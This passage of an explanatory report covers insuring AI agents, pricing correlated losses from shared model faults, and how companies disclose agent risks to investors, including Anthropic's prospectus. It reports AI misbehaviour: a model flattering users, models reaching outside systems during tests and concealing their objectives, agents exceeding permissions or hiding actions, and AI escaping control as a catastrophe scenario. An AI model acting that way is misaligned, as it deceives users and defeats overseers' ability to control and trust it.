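Discounts could also make agents safer by rewarding firms that adopt better controls. A survey of German businesses found that cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with about 250% across the economy. Some of that difference may exist because insurers chose more careful customers. American anaesthetists offer a stronger precedent. Their insurers pooled claims, worked out what was going wrong and cut premiums by 15 to 25% for doctors who adopted safer practices. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and researchers widely credit the programme with much of the improvement.

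### Pricing from records of what agents do

Xu and colleagues propose a more detailed method, which they call trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the record of an agent's tool calls and messages during a task. The price depends on the trace together with the customer and the task. The method has three stages:

1. Software sorts each action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment.
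2. It scores the action on five points: whether anyone can undo it, how much it could affect, how uncertain its result is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The first score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data adds no risk.
3. It combines the scores with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate what the insurer would have to pay.

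The expected payment for one task is

L = p × v × (1 − r) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where p is the chance of a claim, v reflects how clearly the agent caused the loss, r is the share the customer agreed to keep, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the policy limit. E means the average over possible losses. Suppose that the only possible loss is $100,000, with a $10,000 deductible and a $50,000 limit. The insurer would pay at most $50,000, or $45,000 if the customer keeps 10%. With p at 1% and v at 0.8, the expected payment is $360.

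The premium then adds a charge for unusually bad outcomes:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected payment + λ × average payment in the worst 5% of cases

The insurer chooses θ to cover its costs and profit, and λ to reflect the cost of keeping money ready for large losses. Two customers with the same expected payout can therefore pay different premiums if one of them could have much larger losses in a bad year.

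In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, a single price for everyone using the same product was wrong by an average of $17,700 per task, while prices based on the trace, the customer and the task were wrong by $569. The improvement is partly to be expected, because the "correct" losses came from rules written for the simulation, not from real claims, and a price that uses the same information as those rules should come close to them.

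Experts who audited 300 of the economic labels accepted 295 unchanged, which supports the reasoning behind the rules but can't confirm the dollar amounts. According to the paper, the results show which pricing policies work better than others but are not rates an insurer could charge.

The study also used 1,000 real traces from coding agents, although the losses attached to them were estimates. Accurate pricing did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only determines who pays for them. When the software used the trace to pause risky actions for review, the average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72%, to about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same result but examined 51.3% of the tasks, compared with 18.8% for the trace method.

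The underlying risk score is only modestly accurate. In a separate check on 5,000 traces, it ranked a more dangerous run above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 68% for a neural network. Xu and colleagues still prefer their score because a customer or claims adjuster can see why it rated an action as risky. That is a reasonable trade-off in insurance, where customers dispute decisions, but the score would rank many dangerous actions too low.

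Better information did not keep the simulated insurer solvent either. Without a charge for the worst cases, premiums covered claims and costs in only 4.5% of simulations. The heaviest charge tested raised that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. These results assume the insurer had no reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves) or other outside money.

The method works only for agents with a defined role, because the number of past traces an insurer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features that affect the price. An agent with ten relevant features and at most 50 steps gives the insurer up to 500 combinations of feature and step to learn from, while an agent that can do anything has no such limit. Relying on past traces is somewhat at odds with Trout and colleagues' warning that data on agents quickly goes out of date, since a new model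 may behave so differently that the insurer has to start collecting comparable traces again.

### When one fault reaches many policyholders

Even an insurer that prices every customer correctly can go bankrupt if their losses come together. Suppose that it sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims and a bill of $10 million. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from the average, is

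$1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $3.1 million

so a typical year costs $10 million, give or take $3 million. Now suppose that all the losses come from one fault in a model that every customer uses. The average is still $10 million, but in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other it pays $1 billion.

The difference matters because an insurer has to keep enough money to survive a bad year. Regulators commonly require enough for all but the worst year in 200. With independent losses, that takes about $19 million. With one shared fault, it takes the full $1 billion. If premiums supply the first $10 million and the rest costs 8% a year to hold, each customer's share of the bill changes as follows:

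| How the losses arise | Money needed | Expected loss per policy | Cost of holding the money, per policy | Total per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $19 million | $10,000 | $720 | $10,720 |
| From one of three separate models | $333 million | $10,000 | $25,900 | $35,900 |
| From one shared model | $1 billion | $10,000 | $79,200 | $89,200 |

The middle row is closest to the present market, in which three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments. In that row, each provider serves a third of the customers and has its own 1% chance of a serious fault. Dividing customers among the three lowers the price substantially, but it is still more than three times what it would be if losses were independent. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, more than two thirds of business leaders were willing to pay at least 10% extra for dedicated AI coverage,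 but this is not evidence that many would pay triple.

Xu and colleagues show that selling more policies averages out independent losses, but not losses caused by a shared fault. In the example, when all customers share one model, the standard deviation of losses is about $99,500 per policy whether the insurer has 1,000 customers or a million.

The risk is smaller than in the extreme case because a serious fault would rarely harm every customer. Providers run several models with different weaknesses, and many agent builders keep a second provider as a backup. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but it can't recover money that a faulty model has already sent. Models from different providers could also share a weakness, such as a flaw in the software that connects agents to their tools.

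There have been small warnings of losses from shared faults. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after finding that it was flattering users and reinforcing some people's delusions. Researchers also found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every user of Salesforce's agents. Trout and colleagues know of no major loss from a shared fault and consider the risk low or manageable for now, but they expect it to grow quickly as firms give agents more important work.

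Insurers currently protect themselves with low limits and exclusions. A limit of $100,000 per customer would cut the worst case in the example from $1 billion to $100 million. Some insurers also exclude losses that begin with a failure at the model provider, but that could remove much of what the customer wanted to insure. This exclusion is also hard to apply. After an agent deletes a database, the insurer has to work out whether the model failed or the deployer set up the agent badly. This may mean rerunning the request on the model alone and examining logs that the deployer may not have kept.

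The rules for grouping losses can matter as much as the exclusions. If one fault makes a shop's agent issue 1,000 wrong refunds of $150, and the policy has a $1,000 deductible per loss, the insurer owes nothing if each refund is a separate loss. If they count as one loss, it owes $149,000. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues recommend stating in the policy whether errors with the same source count as a single loss.

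### Losses above $50 billion

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update disabled computers around the world, falls below that threshold, with losses of some tens of billions of dollars in the United States. Trout and colleagues place events such as an AI-assisted biological attack, or advanced systems escaping human control, above it.

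The $50 billion ceiling is a rule of thumb, but there are good reasons to have a ceiling. That amount is more than three times annual global spending on cyber insurance. A disaster that large could hit many customers and several kinds of insurance at once. It could also cause share prices to fall, especially those of AI companies, just when insurers needed to sell investments to pay claims. Insurers cannot charge enough in ordinary years to prepare for this, because few customers would pay that much.

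Insurers could add to the damage from an AI disaster by suddenly withdrawing cover. After September 11, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted large construction projects and grounded airlines that needed insurance to fly, until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues suggest three ways to provide cover before an AI disaster makes it urgent.

The first is a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The leading AI companies would insure one another, as American nuclear operators have done since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Each member would have a reason to check the others' safety, because it would help pay for their mistakes. However, few companies would share the cost, so a $60 billion loss divided equally among three members would still leave each paying $20 billion.

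Catastrophe bonds, which provide only about 0.5% of cyber coverage, would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up money in advance and receive high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The money is certain to be available because investors set aside $1 billion for every $1 billion of cover, but this also makes the cover expensive. Investors would also know much less than the AI companies about how likely a disaster was, so they would probably demand a higher return.

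The government would bear the largest losses. In the American system for nuclear accidents, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry pays about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. Under the same arrangement for AI, a $100 billion disaster would leave taxpayers with about $86.5 billion, so the insurers' and industry's shares would have to be much larger to keep most of the cost with the industry.

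A backstop can encourage recklessness if companies expect the government to pay for their mistakes. Trout and colleagues cite the American terrorism insurance programme as evidence, describing it as a straight subsidy. The nuclear system, by contrast, has earned the government a modest profit. They argue that governments already carry much of the risk from AI, because no government could credibly refuse to help after a national disaster. A government that agreed to a backstop before a disaster could charge AI companies for it and require them to improve their security.

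## How investors learn of the risk and weigh it

When neither insurance nor a contract covers a loss from an agent, the company's shareholders bear it. They rarely see how the company supervises its agents, so they depend on what the law requires it to disclose. Companies mention AI risks far more often than they did in 2020, but they seldom give enough detail for investors to quantify those risks.

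### What a risk factor is

A risk factor is a danger to the business that a listed company must describe to investors. American companies list their risk factors in Form S-1, which they file before first selling shares to the public, and then in an annual report called Form 10-K. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) explains that a false or incomplete filing can lead to shareholder lawsuits, criminal charges and penalties from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets. British companies must describe their principal risks under the Companies Act 2006.

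Fear of lawsuits encourages companies to publish long lists of risks. If a company's shares fall after an accident it never warned about, shareholders may claim that it misled them, and an earlier warning weakens that claim. A 1995 American law also protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. Apple (2026) cites this law in a document for its shareholders and refers them to the risks in its annual report. The protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares, when buyers can sue over an important omission without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

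Suppose that one more warning costs $1,000 in lawyers' time, and that omitting it would add $50 million to the cost of lawsuits if the danger came true. The company should include the warning if the probability is above

$1,000 / $50,000,000 = 1 in 50,000

A reader therefore can't tell from the list whether a danger is remote or likely. The company could add a probability, but American rules don't generally require one, and publishing one can cause trouble. If a company puts the chance of a serious agent accident at 1% a year and one happens a month later, shareholders will ask how it reached that figure, and the victims will use it to argue that the company foresaw the harm. Anthropic lists its own public statements about AI risk as a risk because they "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*).

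Companies have less freedom to be vague about problems that have already happened. In 2021 an American appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit proceed against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had left its general security warnings unchanged after finding a flaw in its Google+ social network. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. A company whose agents have already misbehaved therefore risks a similar lawsuit if it describes such behaviour only as a possibility.

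### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in the filing's main part, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic's risk factors total 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

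Anthropic expects that its models could lead to claims for product liability, negligence, breach of consumer protection law and failure to warn. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that such claims could concern what the models write, what autonomous agents do or how customers use them. Anthropic told investors that nobody has settled whether AI is a product or a service, and that the answer could affect how much it owes. It also disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from it in October about consumer protection, privacy and product safety.

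Reuters had seen a draft in September and reported on it in *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Anthropic said in the draft that its agents keep deep access to customers' systems and can run for days, which increases the harm an error could do. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the company warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" and that it is unclear when an agent's action binds the deployer.

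The warning about caps matters a great deal to investors. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes Anthropic's consumer terms as capping liability at the greater of $100 and the customer's payments over the past 12 months. A customer who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240. If one fault cost a million such customers $10,000 each, Anthropic would owe up to $240 million with the cap and up to $10 billion without it.

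The prospectus is most useful to investors where it describes things that have already happened. According to Herrera, Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, so that share would be $0.8 to $1.2 billion a quarter. Almazora reports that Anthropic also described four models that reached outside systems during security tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. The company has suspended some of these tests and paused its higher-risk training environments. It recently delayed training a new model by more than a month, and warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and help competitors.

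Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, and they have become better at concealing their objectives. The company told investors that its ability to measure how well the models follow its intentions "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also doubts that it could insure against a catastrophe, because any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity.

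Readers disagree about how frank the prospectus is. Mills calls its warnings the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks Anthropic plays down the gravest danger, the threat to humanity, by mentioning it only briefly and treating its models' misbehaviour mostly as an ordinary business problem. Mowshowitz has the better argument here, because a company can list many risks and still disclose little about the worst one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25%, but the passages on catastrophe that Nolan quotes from the prospectus contain no such figure.

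### Apple and Alphabet

Apple expanded its AI warnings in the annual report it filed on November 3. It told investors that agents may enter systems without permission, change code, send messages and complete transactions. It also warned of agents "exceeding permissions, defying directions or resisting instructions" or concealing what they have done. The passages Herrera quotes describe what agents can or may do and mention no incident at Apple.

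Alphabet was more direct in its recent filing. It disclosed that it had seen agents act outside their intended scope during tests, and warned that such behaviour could lead to "severe or catastrophic security and societal incidents".

| Company | Main business | What it told investors about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI models and agents | Liability is unsettled, caps may fail, and models broke into real systems during tests |
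| Alphabet | Advertising, cloud computing and AI models | Agents exceeded their scope in tests, and the results could be catastrophic |
| Apple | Phones, computers and services | Agents may act without permission or hide their actions |

Anthropic and Alphabet have more to report than Apple because they train some of the most capable models and test them for dangerous behaviour. These differences therefore don't show that Apple is safer or more evasive. Apple's warning contains little that its shareholders could not have learned from the news.

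### How often companies disclose AI risks

Two studies have measured disclosure across whole stock markets. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 American annual reports from over 7,000 companies. For *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), Jaworski and Sutton used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 British companies.

| | American study | British study |
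|---|---|---|
| How it found AI risks | Keywords in the risk section | Keywords, then a language model |
| Share mentioning AI risk at the start | 4% for 2020 | 2.8% of reports published in 2020 |
| Share at the end | 43% for 2024 | 41.2% of reports published in 2025 |
| Check on accuracy | 385 keyword matches, two of them wrong | 474 passages that a person labelled |

The final figures cover roughly the same period, since most reports published in 2025 describe 2024. Two different methods in two countries gave almost the same result, so the rise is unlikely to be a quirk of measurement. It has probably continued, as 66.4% of the 339 British reports that Jaworski and Sutton had collected by April 2026 mentioned AI risk.

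The keyword search rarely picked up text that had nothing to do with AI, but the researchers didn't measure how much relevant text it missed. To learn which risks companies described, they read 444 sentences from 50 companies, and two of them labelled each sentence independently. They agreed on 82 to 95.5% of the labels, depending on the type of risk. Some agreement happens by luck, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

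κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 if two people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. It ranged from 0.60 for competitive risks to 0.82 for risks to society. The 0.60 is only moderate, because two people would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance alone.

The companies wrote most about legal and competitive risks. The researchers found no mention of people losing jobs to AI, of dangerous abilities in AI systems or of risks from several agents working together. Only 20 of the 50 companies were a random sample of the whole market, and finding no mention among those 20 is consistent with up to about 14% of all companies mentioning such a risk. In Britain, the language model found risks to the workforce in 8.5% of reports from 2025, up from 0.3% in 2020.

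Jaworski and Sutton use a language model in two stages. It first classifies each passage as describing a risk, a use of AI, a supplier, a past harm or nothing specific. It then sorts each risk by type and rates how much detail the company gives. "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" gets the lowest rating, because almost any company could write it. A company that names the systems it is changing, the budget and the deadline gets the highest rating, "substantive".

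The model found about 98 of the 101 test passages that described a risk (97%) and wrongly labelled about 20 others as risks, so 82% of its risk labels were correct. These errors are too few to explain a rise from 2.8% to 41.2%. But the test was lenient, because a single person labelled the passages and then reviewed every disagreement after seeing the model's answer. The model was also much less reliable at sorting risks into types, so the 8.5% figure for workforce risks is rough.

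Of the British reports from 2025, 643 mentioned an AI risk, but only 67 of those, or 4.3% of all the reports, had substantive disclosure. Each report was rated by how most of its risk passages were rated. A report with one detailed passage and three general ones would not count as substantive, so more than 4.3% may contain something useful. Among reports that mention AI risk, the substantive share has stayed near 10% since 2023, so companies have written more about the risk without becoming more specific.

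Companies almost never reported a harm that had already happened. The model flagged seven of the 9,821 reports, and the researchers read the passages and confirmed incidents in only four. Agents and other AI systems certainly caused more incidents than that, but a mistake such as a wrong refund is too small to matter to a large company's shareholders. Jaworski and Sutton conclude that annual reports are the wrong place to look for incidents. They suggest several reasons for the reports' vagueness, including inexperienced boards and the fear that details could create liability.

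Neither study shows how many companies warn about agents in particular. The American study's keyword list doesn't include "agent". In the British study, the researchers used a model to look for companies' use of agents, but they left out those results because they hadn't checked them for accuracy.

### Turning the risk into a valuation

An investor values a company by estimating its future profits and discounting them, since money next year is worth less than money today. An agent can change those profits in four main ways:

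yearly effect = savings − profit lost to competitors − routine liabilities − p × L

where p is the yearly chance of a rare large loss and L is its size. If the effect continues forever, its value today is the yearly effect divided by r, the return that the investor requires.

Suppose a listed retailer has 1,000 support staff who cost $50,000 each. An agent that costs $5 million lets it cut 400 of those jobs, which saves $20 million a year. Customers' shopping agents compare prices and move 5% of the retailer's $200 million in online sales to competitors. The retailer makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of those sales. Routine errors cost $1 million a year, and there is a 0.5% chance each year of a $400 million loss. An investor requires a 10% return and ignores taxes.

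| Effect | Yearly amount | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Net savings | +$15 million | +$150 million |
| Profit lost to competitors | −$4 million | −$40 million |
| Routine liabilities | −$1 million | −$10 million |
| Rare large loss | −$2 million | −$20 million |
| Total | +$8 million | +$80 million |

The investor can estimate the savings from the retailer's staff numbers and the routine liabilities from its past claims. The probability of the large loss is much harder to estimate. If it were 2.5% instead of 0.5%, the agent would add nothing to the company's value. A risk factor that reads "our agents may cause significant losses" would be accurate at either probability. An insurer's premium would be a better clue, but companies rarely publish what they pay.

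The savings may not last either. If competitors buy similar agents and cut their prices, the retailer will have to cut its prices too. If the savings last only five years, they are worth about $57 million, and the agent lowers the retailer's value by $13 million overall. The retailer might still need the agent, because it would lose even more if it kept its old costs.

Investors might also demand a higher return if many companies use the same model. An accident at one retailer hardly affects an investor who owns shares in 500 companies, but a fault in a shared model could hurt dozens of them at once. If the required return rises from 10% to 11%, the agent's value falls from $80 million to about $73 million.

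PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, did something similar with scores before Anthropic published its prospectus. It gave the company's governance an 8.0 and expected the filing to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5. It also wanted a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029, and without one it expected investors to keep demanding a lower share price. Such scores help investors compare companies, but they don't separate the cost of a possible agent accident from other factors.

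### What investors have done so far

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite its warnings. The company priced them at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97 while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

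Investors may still have weighed the danger. Suppose they saw a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion liability. At a required return of 10%, that would take $10 billion off Anthropic's value, or less than 1% of $1.5 trillion. On the first day alone, the company's value fell by about $260 billion between the opening price and the close. Investors can take a risk seriously without any visible effect on the price of a company this large, as long as they expect its profits to grow fast enough. Dina (2026) reports in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that the investment bank Needham set a target of $150 a share.

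Apple's shares fell by about 2% on the day it filed its new warning about agents. Herrera links the fall to the cost of memory chips and slower growth in Apple's services business, both of which matter more to its profits. To isolate the effect of one piece of news, researchers subtract the movement they would have expected anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return given the market's movement

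Even this rarely settles a single case, because if a share typically moves 1.5% a day anyway, news has to move it by about 3% to stand out from the usual movement.

Investors have reacted much more visibly to competition from agents. On February 3, 2026, Thomson Reuters shares fell by about 16% and RELX shares by about 14%, after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Cowork agent do legal work. Both companies sell legal information. The falls reflect investors' fear that customers will leave, and investors may be wrong about how many will.

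The break-in at Hugging Face does not show how the stock market responds, because neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had listed shares. The nearest comparison is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when CrowdStrike's shares fell by 11% in a day. That fall suggests investors respond once a large loss has happened and they know who may have to pay.

Lenders rely partly on rating agencies, which judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. A loss caused by an AI agent would matter to the agencies only if it threatened repayment, and they can respond long after the loss. Moody's lowered its outlook for the credit bureau Equifax in May 2019 because of a data breach that Equifax had disclosed in September 2017.

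Shareholders can also ask for better information. In 2024 a proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the votes, and a similar one at Netflix won about 43%. Both failed, but results that high put pressure on managers. The proposals concerned AI in general and came before companies used agents widely. At Anthropic, such a proposal would need the founders' support to pass, because a company the founders control holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

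### Private gains and public costs

When the retailer stops paying the 400 clerks' wages, its profits rise and its share price may too. If each clerk is out of work for six months and then earns $5,000 a year less for ten years, they lose $75,000 each, or $30 million in total. The retailer pays none of this except any severance the law or their contracts require. Taxpayers cover unemployment benefits, and the government loses some income tax.

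Society may still gain, since customers could get lower prices and the clerks could do useful work elsewhere. But the retailer does not have to share its savings with the clerks who lost their jobs, and its share price reflects only what its owners expect to receive.

Companies rarely list job losses as a risk factor because risk factors describe dangers to shareholders. If an agent deletes a client's records, the client can sue the company, which puts shareholders' money at risk. A clerk usually can't sue merely because software took over the job. Replacing the clerk saves the company money, and it becomes a risk to shareholders only if customers leave, staff strike or the government taxes automation.

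Shareholders don't bear the whole cost of the largest accidents either, because they can lose no more than their shares are worth. If the retailer is worth $300 million and has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm, the expected harm is $5 million a year, but its shareholders expect to lose only

0.005 × $300 million = $1.5 million

Preventing the accident is worth $5 million a year to everyone together. A company that cares only about its share price would spend up to $1.5 million a year on prevention, because the other $3.5 million falls on lenders and victims.

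Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, argues that a prospectus covers how AI could harm shareholders but not how it could harm anyone else. Chakravorti, who worked with the charity Oxfam to compile a register of 103 AI risks, notes that Anthropic's prospectus mentions excessive reliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti proposes that companies publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" reporting who checks their AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

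That would also be useful to investors, because poor supervision can lead to lawsuits. But companies could fill the new document with the same general language they use now. The British results suggest that many would, unless a regulator set specific questions and someone outside the company checked the answers.

Anthropic already has a broader duty than most companies. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", in the words of its prospectus. Under Delaware law, however, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.
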